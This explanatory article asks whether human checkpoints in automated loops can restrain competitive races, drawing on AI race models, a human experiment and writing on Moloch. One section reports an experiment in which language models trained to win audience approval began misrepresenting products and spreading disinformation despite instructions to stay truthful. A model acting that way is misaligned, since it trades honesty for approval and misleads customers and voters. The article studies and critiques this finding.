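# Human checkpoints in automated decision loops as a safeguard against competitive races

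## What is a human checkpoint, and which places in a loop are key?

A human checkpoint is a point where an automated process must stop until a person with the authority to refuse decides whether it may continue. For example, a bank may hold large transfers until an employee releases them, and a shopping assistant may find goods by itself but stop at the payment page. Some writers on artificial intelligence also want to use checkpoints to restrain competitive races. When rival companies or armies hand decisions to AI systems, competition may push each to drop precautions that all would rather keep. These writers propose leaving people in charge of the decisions on which the rest of the system depends, so that someone can slow the race, refuse to continue it, or renegotiate its terms.

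Such arrangements are usually called "human in the loop", a phrase people use loosely. Technology leaders promise that there will always be humans in the loop, Axios (2025) noted in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now*, but it remains unclear who these humans are, what the loop is and where they fit into it.

### Automated decision loops

An automated decision loop is a repeating process in which machines observe, decide and act, and the results feed into the next round. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides a control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, and treats goal-setting as a separate ability. A person or organisation can therefore choose the goal while machines carry out every step towards it.

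Automated trading is an example. A program reads the current prices, compares them with its forecast and sends an order to buy or sell. The order shifts the price a little, and in the next round the program reads the new price, as do other firms' programs. A round may take less than a thousandth of a second. People choose the strategy and the amount of money at risk, but nobody looks at most individual orders.

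A missile warning system is a slower loop with far more at stake. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine, computers estimate where the missile is heading, and radars search for the same object. Officers judge whether the attack is real before the warning goes to political leaders. If the leaders respond by sending bombers into the air, the other state's sensors detect them, and that state must decide how to respond. Each round takes minutes, and people carry out several of its steps.

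In both examples, one side's action becomes an observation for the other. A trading firm or a state can end up in a spiral with a rival even if both run their loops well.

### Four roles for a person

A person can do four different jobs in or around such a loop.

| Role | In automated trading | In missile warning | Usual name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Choosing the strategy and the largest acceptable loss | Deciding what counts as an attack and which responses are available | Human in command |
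| Approving an action | Releasing an unusually large order | Confirming a warning before it goes to the leaders | Human in the loop |
| Interrupting an action | Switching the program off while it trades | Calling off an automatic interception | Human on the loop |
| Reviewing afterwards | Examining the day's trades after the market closes | Investigating a false alarm | None that is settled |

A person "in the loop" must approve an action before the machine takes it, so the machine waits if they do nothing. A person "on the loop" supervises a machine that acts unless they intervene, which means it keeps running even if they fall asleep.

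Approval is always a checkpoint under the definition at the head of this section. Goal-setting is one if the loop cannot start or restart without it. The power to interrupt may be useful, but it is not a checkpoint, because the process continues unless somebody objects in time. Review comes too late to be a checkpoint for the action under review, but it is one for the next round if the process has to wait for the result.

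American military doctrine makes much the same distinctions. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override, so a weapon with a person on the loop still counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human operator has selected.

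The directive itself, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), also combines autonomous operation with a human checkpoint. A weapon can proceed without further operator input within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. If it cannot complete an engagement within those limits, it must either break off or get further input from an operator before it continues. Other groups draw the lines elsewhere, and Just Security complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning.

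Another way to sort these arrangements is by how much the person's answer can change the result. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) does this using oracle machines, a concept from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is a program that stops at certain points, puts a question to an outside source and carries on with the answer. Here the source is a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if the computation can branch at that point and the branches do not all have the same set of possible outputs. Stopping the machine with no output does not count as a branch.

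Their example is a program that plans a car journey:

- It may offer one route, which the driver accepts or rejects. Chiodo and colleagues call this "trivial monitoring", since there is no real query.
- It may offer several routes and let the driver choose, which they call "endpoint action": one real query, at the very end.
- It may consult the driver throughout, from where and when to travel to the number of stops. This is "involved interaction", with more than one real query and no fixed limit on how many.

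They expect the setups that rely most on human input to be the safest. They also concede that people do not behave like abstract oracles. A driver can answer twenty yes-or-no questions but cannot pick from a list of 2²⁰ (over a million) routes, although the two tasks are mathematically equivalent.

The two ways of sorting can classify the same person differently. A driver who must accept the single route before the car moves is in the loop by the test of silence. Chiodo and colleagues would classify that driver's role as trivial monitoring, which they match with humans on the loop. Their scale measures what a person contributes to an answer, and a bare refusal contributes nothing, though they still call the power to stop a crucial safety role. A refusal may matter more between competitors, because a company that halts a product launch changes its rivals' situation even though its own process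 has produced no output.

### Which nodes are key?

A checkpoint takes time, and in a competition that delay may lose business or a battle. No competitor can tolerate a checkpoint at every step, so each has to choose where to put the few it can.

Justin Shovelain and Elliot McKernon offered a criterion in a post called "Keep humans in the loop", written for Convergence Analysis, an organisation that does research on AI strategy. LessWrong's *Convergence Analysis (org)*, a page that lists the organisation's posts on that forum, gives the date as 19 April 2023. They use "loop" very broadly, for systems of government, production or education as much as for software, and their underlying claim is that people's empathy for those they deal with restrains competition. The criterion is about which people to keep. (The phrase "key nodes" comes from a reader's comment under the post.)

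Shovelain and McKernon borrow from graph theory, the mathematics of networks. Each person is a point, or vertex, and a line, or edge, joins two people who deal with each other. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there. A leaf is a vertex of degree one, a person with a single contact. A cut vertex is one whose removal splits the rest of the network into disconnected parts. Shovelain and McKernon would rather automate leaves than high-degree cut vertices.

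In an example network of seven people, Ana, Ben and Carla work at one trading firm and all deal with one another. At a rival firm, Fay deals with Emil and Goran, who have no contact with each other. Dora supervises trading at the exchange and deals with Ben and Carla at the first firm and Emil and Fay at the second. The network has nine edges, one for each pair of people who deal with each other. A person's degree is the number of people they deal with. Dora has degree four; Ben, Carla and Fay have three; Ana and Emil have two; and Goran, the only leaf, has one.

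If Goran is removed, the other six can all still reach one another, directly or through colleagues. Removing Dora splits the network into two groups of three, one at each firm, so nine of the fifteen possible pairs among the remaining six people lose all connection. By this criterion, an exchange that wants to automate somebody's work should start with Goran and leave Dora until last.

In the same network, the number of contacts a person has doesn't determine how much they hold the network together. Ben and Fay have three contacts each. Removing Ben leaves everyone else connected, because Carla and Ana provide other routes. Removing Fay isolates Goran, which disconnects five of the fifteen remaining pairs. Shovelain and McKernon name only the two ends of the scale and give no rule for the cases between them. One reasonable rule is to count the pairs that each person's removal disconnects,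 which puts Dora first with nine, Fay second with five, and everyone else at zero.

The criterion also treats automation as deleting the person's position, although the software that replaces Dora would keep passing data between the two firms, probably faster than she did. Automating her job removes a route by which someone at one firm could warn, question or persuade someone at the other through people alone. For such cases, Shovelain and McKernon suggest connecting the people on either side of the automated layer. A direct line between Ben and Emil would be enough here, since the network would then stay connected without Dora.

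A graph of who deals with whom doesn't show the direction or timing of those dealings, so it misses at least two things that should affect where the checkpoints go. One is whether an action can be undone. Suppose Goran, who has only one contact, is the employee who sends the firm's money abroad, and nobody can reverse a payment. Judged by the graph, he is the first person to replace, but he may be the last if we judge by the damage one wrong action could do. The officer who passes on a missile warning can be in the same position, with few contacts and very little time for anyone to correct a mistake.

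The other omission is the number of later decisions that a choice affects. A manager who sets the day's loss limit in the morning makes one decision that governs every order the program sends until evening, while a clerk who approves a single order affects only that order. Yet the manager may well have fewer contacts than the clerk. Showing the difference would require a second graph, with decisions as vertices and arrows from each decision to those that depend on it, and a count of how many decisions can be reached from each starting point.

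A key node is a position that many later decisions depend on, or one that connects separate parts of the system. If a decision made anywhere else is irreversible, that is a reason to put a checkpoint there too. These considerations can favor different positions, and no formula is available for weighing them against each other.

### Catching errors and changing a race

A coordination failure is an outcome that all parties would prefer to avoid but that results from their separate choices, even when each judges its own interest correctly. For example, when one spectator at a football match stands up to see better, the people behind have to stand too, and eventually everyone is standing with the same view as before.

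Two games from game theory describe the situations that matter most here. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. For example, two brokers might each have an employee check large orders. A broker who drops the check is faster and takes customers from a rival who keeps it. If the rival has already dropped it, the broker can stop losing customers by dropping it too. So both drop the check and end up with the same split of customers as before, but without the safeguard.

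In a stag hunt, each player does best to cooperate if they expect the other to cooperate, and to defect if they don't. Two hunters can catch a stag together, and either can catch a hare alone. Each would prefer a share of the stag, but a hunter who suspects the other will chase a hare had better do the same, because a lone hunter who waits for a stag gets nothing.

The difference affects what a checkpoint would have to achieve. Two hunters need only convince each other that they will stay, but two brokers who make the same promises would each still gain by breaking them. The brokers also need something that makes defection less rewarding, such as a penalty or the prospect of retaliation next month.

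A checkpoint can catch errors in one system, as when an employee notices an extra zero in an order. It can also change how rivals behave towards each other, as when two firms each hold back a risky product because a person at each has the power to hold it and has reason to believe that the other will too. Catching the error may do nothing to keep a rival from dropping its own check, while the person who holds back the product might still alter the race despite being a poor judge of technical faults or prone to automation bias (accepting a machine's proposal without enough independent scrutiny).

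Most arguments for keeping humans in the loop concern single systems. In *Humans in the Loop*, a law review study, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list several roles for the person. The first is correction, which they divide into correcting errors, adapting a decision to the situation and correcting bias. Others concern resilience, justification, dignity and accountability. A person could fill any of these roles well inside one organisation while competition with other organisations continued unchanged.

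In a December 2023 talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman supposed that the technical problem was under control and the most powerful AI systems were basically doing what people intended (Schulman, 2023). He argued that once such systems outperform humans at basically all jobs, there will still be strong economic incentives to give them more decision-making power, up to running whole companies, and that those companies might operate much faster than ones run by people. In that scenario, an inspector could find no faults in any single system, and companies would still face pressure to remove the inspector.

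Chin and colleagues add that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. Two brokers may each be fully in control of their own trading but together have no control over where their rivalry is going. A checkpoint inside one firm helps it control its own trading. Whether the checkpoint also helps control the rivalry depends on what the other firm knows about it and does in response.

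The two effects can also occur in one act, which makes some of the best-known cases hard to interpret. An officer who recognises a missile alarm as false and does not pass it on has caught an error and may also have prevented a war. Which effect the case is evidence for depends on what the officer would have done if the alarm had been true. If the officer would have reported it at once, a more accurate sensor would have served just as well.

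## What does "Moloch" name, and when does competition erode safety?

"Moloch" is a name for the pressure that leads everyone in a race to give up something they value to compete, even though nobody ends up ahead. A race can end badly in this way even if nobody in it makes a mistake.

### From "Howl" to Slate Star Codex

In the Bible, Moloch is a god whose worshippers sacrifice children to him. *Moloch's bargain*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, traces the modern use to Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis*, where a factory machine appears as Moloch and swallows its workers. Allen Ginsberg took the idea from Lang for his 1955 poem "Howl". Its second part repeats the name 39 times and applies it to prisons, armies, money and governments.

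Writers on AI picked up the name from Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*, published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 30 July 2014. Alexander reads the poem as an answer to the question of who keeps things the way they are if everybody hates them. He doesn't think a demon does, but he thinks picturing the system as an agent makes it easier to notice that it isn't one.

He gives fourteen examples. In one, a few rats arrive on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time on art. They multiply until food runs short. A group that gives up art to look for food then loses slightly fewer members in each generation than the others, until no rat makes art. Food is still short, because the population is as large as the island can feed.

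The other examples have roughly the same structure. Competitors all want more of one thing, and one of them finds a way to get it by giving up something else they value. Those who do the same prosper, while the rest fall behind or disappear. Once every remaining competitor has made the sacrifice, their relative positions are about the same as before, but each is worse off. Competitors might give up human checkpoints in this way.

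In the first ten examples, the competition is strong enough to eliminate anyone who refuses to go along. In the last four it is weaker, but people's incentives still keep a wasteful arrangement going. For example, scientists might all prefer stricter statistical methods, but a scientist who switches alone will have fewer striking results to publish.

Alexander uses "Moloch" for both stag hunts and prisoner's dilemmas, although they need different remedies. He imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who stops or fails to enforce the rule. If everyone stopped at once, nobody would have a reason to start again, so the country resembles a stag hunt. He also describes garment manufacturers who would like to pay their workers more but can't, because rivals would undercut them. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, like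 the two brokers who drop their checks on large orders.

### What holds competition back

If competition works like this, it's odd that people still have any art or leisure. Alexander offers four explanations.

"Meditations on Moloch" lists four things that limit the damage competition does. The first is excess resources. When there is more than enough to go round, competitors can waste some and still survive. The second is physical limits. A slaveholder who stops feeding his slaves gets less work out of them, so even a cruel one has a selfish reason to feed them. The third is that competition often serves people. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer conditions that Ethiopian workers will accept. The fourth is coordination, meaning an agreement and some way of enforcing it. Governments provide this, and so do students who shun classmates for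 cheating.

He expects technology to weaken all four. Machines don't need food or sleep, which removes some of the physical limits. If digital minds can copy themselves quickly, their numbers will grow until they have used up any surplus. A robot that picks coffee removes the plantation's reason to treat its pickers well, and people without work have little money to spend, so they soon stop mattering as customers too. He thinks the internet helps coordination by letting people find each other and organise, but that untraceable ways of trading could make some rules impossible to enforce, and that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) would be stronger than everyone trying to coordinate against it.

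Alexander hopes to put a superintelligence with human values in charge of all the competitors at once, which is a very different remedy from a human checkpoint inside a single competitor.

Critics think Alexander exaggerates the problem. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* calls the essay too pessimistic and objects that it seems to assume people are 100% selfish, when even 95% would give niceness a chance. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in "Moloch Hasn't Won" that competition is rarely perfect. The rats in Alexander's essay lose their art only because every minute they spend on it leads to deaths, whereas a firm with savings, loyal customers or a patent can pay for a precaution that its rivals have dropped and still be in business next year.

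Alexander would accept some of this, since he describes the present as an unusually safe time in which people still have room for art and philosophy. He and his critics disagree mainly about how much slack there is and whether it will last. Both may vary from one race to another, so it helps to know how much slack a competitor needs before it can be careful.

### How far ahead must the leader be?

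Nine months before Alexander's essay, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, published a mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI. It has four main quantities:

- The number of teams, *n*.
- Each team's capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The larger *μ* is, the more skill matters compared with taking risks.
- Each team's safety, *s*, which it chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
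- The enmity between teams, *e*, from 0 (they don't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

A team's score is its capability *c* minus its safety level *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

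Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking isn't worth the risk when *s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if its lead is at least *e*.

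With enmity at 0.5, a leader that is 0.4 ahead can keep its safety level at 0.8, which leaves a 20% chance of disaster. The rival could win by cutting its own safety level to 0.4, but it would gain nothing, because its expected payoff is 0.4 whether it wins that way or comes second.

If the rival improves until it is only 0.05 behind, the leader can maintain a safety level of just 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If the leader tried to keep its safety at 0.8, the rival could win with a safety level of almost 0.75, which it would much prefer to the payoff of 0.4 it expects from second place. The leader's skill and goals haven't changed, but it has to give up nearly all its precautions because the rival has almost caught up.

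We can also use the model to estimate roughly how much the Nintil objection matters, if we treat selfishness as enmity (which is a simplification). Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.95 lets a leader who is 0.4 ahead raise its safety only from 0.40 to 0.42, while halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 would raise it to 0.80. So goodwill improves safety considerably in a close race only if there is a lot of it.

The overall risk is the average risk across all the capabilities that chance might assign. The following figures come from setting *μ* = 2 in the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for different states of knowledge.

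| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Enmity and extra teams make a disaster more likely here and, more surprisingly, so does knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if that capability is low, so a reckless winner is likely only when all the teams are weak. When every team's capability is public, even a strong winner will take large risks if the second team is close behind.

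The pattern has exceptions. When enmity is low and skill matters little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams reduces the risk because a weak team is less likely to win.

The dangerous information in this model is about capability, and teams have no way to promise a level of safety or to check whether a rival has kept its promise. The model therefore doesn't show that rivals should hide their precautions from one another. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams on better terms might agree to move away from the equilibrium.

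They also assume that precautions only slow a team down. A commenter on *AI arms race*, a LessWrong post about the model, objected that developers may need some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. If so, competition would remove only the precautions that don't help a team win, which might well include a person with the authority to refuse.

### Do people race like this?

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put paid volunteers into a similar race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Each volunteer played a company competing with one other to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round.

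Players always earned more in a round by playing Unsafe. They earned 2.4 units against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for playing Safe. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. Losers faced no risk of a setback, but a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer one and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

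The kind of game depends on the maximum risk. The table below shows each player's expected earnings, in units, if both players make the same choice in every round.

| Choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

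At 10%, two Unsafe players do slightly better than two Safe ones, so racing isn't a coordination failure. At 60% and 90%, each player does best by matching the other and both prefer mutual safety, which makes the game a stag hunt. But players could change their choice as they went. Someone who plays Unsafe once and Safe from then on beats an always-Safe rival by half a step and takes the whole prize at little risk. This is why Fernández Domingos and Han find that unconditional safety is never stable once players can respond to each other.

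They registered two main predictions in advance: that people would play Safe more often at a 90% maximum risk than at 60%, and that a person's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a choice between gambles, would predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither. Players chose Unsafe in about 56% of their decisions at both levels. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, the figure was 64%. (These averages leave out the first round.)

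Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. In one version of the analysis, a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by about 2.3. People who began with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later.

The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed regression, the effect when both players have just played Safe is only just statistically significant (p = 0.048). For players who have just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect is reversed, and those further ahead are slightly more likely to play Unsafe again. If the analysis leaves out people's first moves, the effect of falling behind is no longer significant. Even the effect of the rival's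 last move falls just short of significance in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance.

Both patterns are also correlations from an exploratory search. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading them as the causal effect of one round on the next, because each move depends on everything both players have done so far. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether the same people would have been more careful without one. Since a setback hurt only the winner, a cautious player could avoid it by losing. Teams in the model of Armstrong and colleagues can't avoid a disaster that way, because it is equally bad for all of them.

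Still, the finding about rivals' moves fits how people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where many copy the other player's last move. If people in real races do the same, one competitor's decision to drop or keep a precaution could spread to the others.

### Training language models to win

Competition can also erode a standard without anyone deciding to drop it. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each text, and an audience of twenty people, simulated by another language model, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of the audience preferred. In a second method, "text feedback", they also trained it to predict the audience's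 reasons.

Another language model checked the messages for problems such as false claims about a product. These results are for text feedback, and the gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, in percentage points above 50%.

| Task and model | Gain | Problem | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
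| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one case, the original product description didn't mention what a watch case was made of, and the trained model described it to customers as silicone. In another, a news report gave a death toll of at least 78, and the trained model wrote 80. The problems increased even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful.

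The paper's summary makes the results sound more dramatic. It reports that a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation, a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts, but omits that Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. For elections, it pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% increase in disinformation that came from Qwen under a different training method. A commenter at Language Log complained of "spurious precision" in such figures, and a decimal place does add little when the audience is twenty simulated people.

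El and Zou tested one result on real people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after, and asked which made them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%, close to its share among the simulated customers. El and Zou ran no such test for elections or social media.

The experiment covers only part of what Alexander describes. In training, each message competed with another by the same model, and no rival firm responded by lowering its own standards. El and Zou found that selecting for an audience's approval can make a model less honest, which would give a company a reason to tolerate some dishonesty if doing so won customers. But it doesn't always win customers. After training, Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products more often but were hardly more popular, so a company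 using that model would have gained almost nothing from the added dishonesty.

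## Why might a human checkpoint change the outcome of a race?

Competition can push rivals to drop a human checkpoint as easily as any other precaution, so the checkpoint can change a race only if it affects how they treat each other while it is in place. There are five arguments that it can have this effect, each based on a different fact about people: they care about others, take time to decide, can refuse, fear blame and have their own lives to lose.

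### Empathy

In *Keep humans in the loop* (2023), Shovelain and McKernon ask why coordination failures don't happen all the time. Part of their answer is that most systems are full of people who deal with other people. They assume that people care to some extent about those they deal with and have some influence over the loop. For example, a worker can object to an order that would hurt someone, and a manager can listen. They expect coordination failures to get worse if software that cares about nobody takes over both jobs, or if the people stay but lose their sympathy for those on the other side.

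The argument for a human checkpoint assumes only that empathy limits the worst results, not that people are selfless. On this view, remote-controlled drones are preferable to fully autonomous ones, even for someone who dislikes both. Automating solitary work such as data entry is also less worrying on this view, because that work involves little human contact.

The obvious objection is that people made nearly all of Alexander's traps, so human presence clearly isn't sufficient to prevent them. Twelve of his fourteen examples consist entirely of people and their organisations (the other two are about rats and cancer cells), and none needs a machine that makes decisions. Shovelain and McKernon's opening example is a contest between countries to attract the rich with low taxes, in which politicians make every decision.

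One of Alexander's stories, which Nintil retells, shows how much empathy it can take to avoid a trap. A thousand fish farms share a lake. A filter costs $300 a month, and each farm without one costs every farm $1 a month in pollution. A farmer who disconnects his filter gains $299 and costs the other farmers $999, so he will keep it only if he values a dollar of theirs at 30 cents or more. A farmer who is 95% selfish, to use Nintil's figure, might value their dollar at 5 cents and would disconnect his filter. If the pollution did ten times as much damage, he would keep it even if he valued their dollar at just 3 cents. A little empathy may therefore be enough when the harm is much larger than the gain, as it would be in a race that risks a catastrophe.

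Shovelain and McKernon can also reply that they only expect failures to be less severe with people in the loop, which is compatible with a long history of human failures. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison. It accepts that human institutions have seized property, revoked rights and driven people to genocide. But it argues that those institutions still relied on people, who kept some influence over them, and that institutions eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs.

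The evidence for the empathy hypothesis is thin. Shovelain and McKernon give examples but no data, and some of the examples don't quite fit. Self-service checkouts can make shopping harder for disabled people, which hurts customers but isn't a coordination failure among shops. Military robots make war less dependent on soldiers' willingness to fight, but that example has as much to do with refusal as with empathy.

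A good test would give several groups of competitors the same payoffs and let people make the decisions in some groups and software in others. The hypothesis predicts that groups run by people will less often reach outcomes that all their members would have preferred to avoid, or that such outcomes will do less damage. It also predicts that this advantage will shrink if the people can't see whom they are harming. If the groups run by people do no better, the hypothesis is wrong for that kind of race.

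The test would have to assign the groups at random. Firms facing the most competition are probably the first to automate, so in a simple comparison of automated and unautomated industries, the effects of competition could look like effects of automation. The software should also take as long over each move as the people do, because otherwise the people's extra time might explain the difference.

### Delay

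A pause gives people time to discover a mistake. An officer can check a second radar, and one government can telephone another to ask what it is doing. This argument holds only if there is something to learn during the pause, rivals can reach each other, and neither can gain much by acting while the other waits.

The last assumption fails in many races because a side that pauses alone falls behind. A company that delays a product for a month, for example, may lose customers to its rival during that month.

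In some races, each side acts only in response to the other, so a pause by either one stops both. In the missile warning loop, for example, a state that keeps its bombers on the ground gives the other state's sensors nothing new to detect. The delay from a human checkpoint should therefore work better in these races than in a race to finish first, where both sides would need to pause.

The outcome also depends on what the rivals can achieve by talking. Nintil imagines how people in Alexander's country of compulsory electric shocks might end the practice. Someone says over dinner that the system is nonsense, and their relatives agree and don't report them. They tell their friends, and the idea spreads until nobody expects anyone to enforce the rule. This works because the country is in a stag hunt, whereas two brokers in a prisoner's dilemma would find it harder to solve their problem by talking.

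A pause helps only if somebody uses the time, and a person who must make a decision at the end of it has a reason to do so. An automatic timer would provide the same pause, but it wouldn't by itself give anyone that reason.

### Refusal

Kulveit and colleagues think humans could gradually lose influence even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. People can withhold that work, so an institution that can't easily replace them has to treat them well enough to keep their consent.

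Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. A government can't harm too much of the population from which it recruits its soldiers and police, because they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and police can also refuse individual orders, and workers can strike.

Kulveit and colleagues also draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive partly because they depended on their citizens for labour, taxes and military service. By contrast, "rentier states" live largely on income such as oil revenue, so they need less from their citizens and can act more independently of them. This is better evidence than anything Shovelain and McKernon offer for empathy, because it compares states that depend on their people to different degrees. But states with oil differ from others in many ways, and the comparison is about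 how a state treats its own people rather than its rivals.

Because people in the loop can refuse, those in charge have a reason to remove them, which is a serious difficulty for human checkpoints. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems, if successfully controlled, don't build independent power bases or challenge authority out of personal conviction. A ruler whose officers might disobey could value this more than any gain in speed.

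An institution can have a human checkpoint without depending on the human. If the law requires a clerk's signature on every large payment but the bank could easily do without the clerk, the clerk's power comes from the law and would end if the law were repealed. Kulveit and colleagues expect rules that require human oversight to serve mostly as "stopgaps", because the more value such rules sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get round them.

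They add that these rules may still be important steps towards something more robust. While institutions still need people, those people can bargain for protections that will remain after the institutions stop needing them. Refusal might also slow the change itself. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If enough people who build AI systems refused to continue, they could interrupt that progress.

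People at the checkpoints would probably have to refuse on more than one side to restrain a race. A strike at one company may just send its customers to a rival, and an officer who disobeys may be replaced by one who obeys. Refusal can restrain a race if the people who refuse are hard to replace and their counterparts also refuse, or if the next move in the race depends on a response that they won't give.

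### An exchange with three checkpoints

An invented example shows how delay and refusal might work together. Two rival states have automated systems, A and B, that respond to each other's military moves. The systems alternate, starting with A. Each move is 20% stronger than the one before, so the first is 1.2 times the starting level and the twentieth is about 38 times that level (1.2²⁰).

Suppose there are human checkpoints after moves 5, 10 and 15. At each one, the person responsible for the next move decides whether to send it, and the exchange ends if they refuse. The table compares people who approve half the time with people who approve 95% of the time.

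| Where the exchange ends | Strength of the last move | Share of exchanges, 50% approval | Share of exchanges, 95% approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After move 5 | 2.5 times the start | 50% | 5% |
| After move 10 | 6.2 times | 25% | 4.8% |
| After move 15 | 15.4 times | 12.5% | 4.5% |
| After move 20 | 38.3 times | 12.5% | 85.7% |

If people approve 50% of the time at each of three checkpoints, 12.5% of exchanges get through all three (0.5³), compared with about 86% if they approve 95% of the time (0.95³). The value of the three checkpoints therefore depends almost entirely on how often people refuse, and approval rates in practice may be closer to 95% than to 50%.

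These figures assume that the three decisions are independent, meaning that approval at one checkpoint does not change the chance of approval at the next. That assumption is doubtful when people see the same faulty data or follow the same orders. In the extreme case, everyone who approves the sixth move also approves the rest, so the other two checkpoints stop nothing, and half of the exchanges get through in the first case and 95% in the second.

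Delay can help even when people rarely refuse. Suppose the machines need one second for each move and each checkpoint takes ten minutes. The full exchange then lasts about half an hour instead of twenty seconds. If the two governments speak during one pause in five, and each such conversation ends the exchange, the chance of getting past a checkpoint is 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76. Again assuming independence, only about 44% of exchanges reach the twentieth move. Without the conversations, the figure would be 86%, and the governments would have little chance to talk if the whole exchange took twenty seconds.

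In the same example, people in B's state must approve moves 6 and 16, and people in A's state must approve move 11. If A's state removes its checkpoint and B's people still approve half the time, one exchange in four gets through instead of one in eight. B's checkpoints still protect both states, because A only responds to B's moves. If A could attack without waiting for B to move, B's refusal wouldn't stop it.

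### Responsibility

People may be more careful when others can blame or sue them by name. In a large organisation, responsibility can be shared among so many people that nobody feels much of it, but a person who signs an approval risks their job, their reputation and perhaps their money. This can affect a race only if that person has enough control to prevent the harm and expects to be blamed for harm to outsiders, not only for losses to their employer.

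Suppose a manager at one of the two brokers would earn a £20,000 bonus for dropping the human check on large orders. If an unchecked order has a 2% chance of causing a crash for which the manager would personally have to pay a £2 million fine, the expected fine is £40,000. The manager would then lose money on average by dropping the check, whatever the other broker does. Changing the payoffs in this way can resolve a prisoner's dilemma, but the effect disappears if the firm promises to pay the fine.

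However, blame may fall on someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

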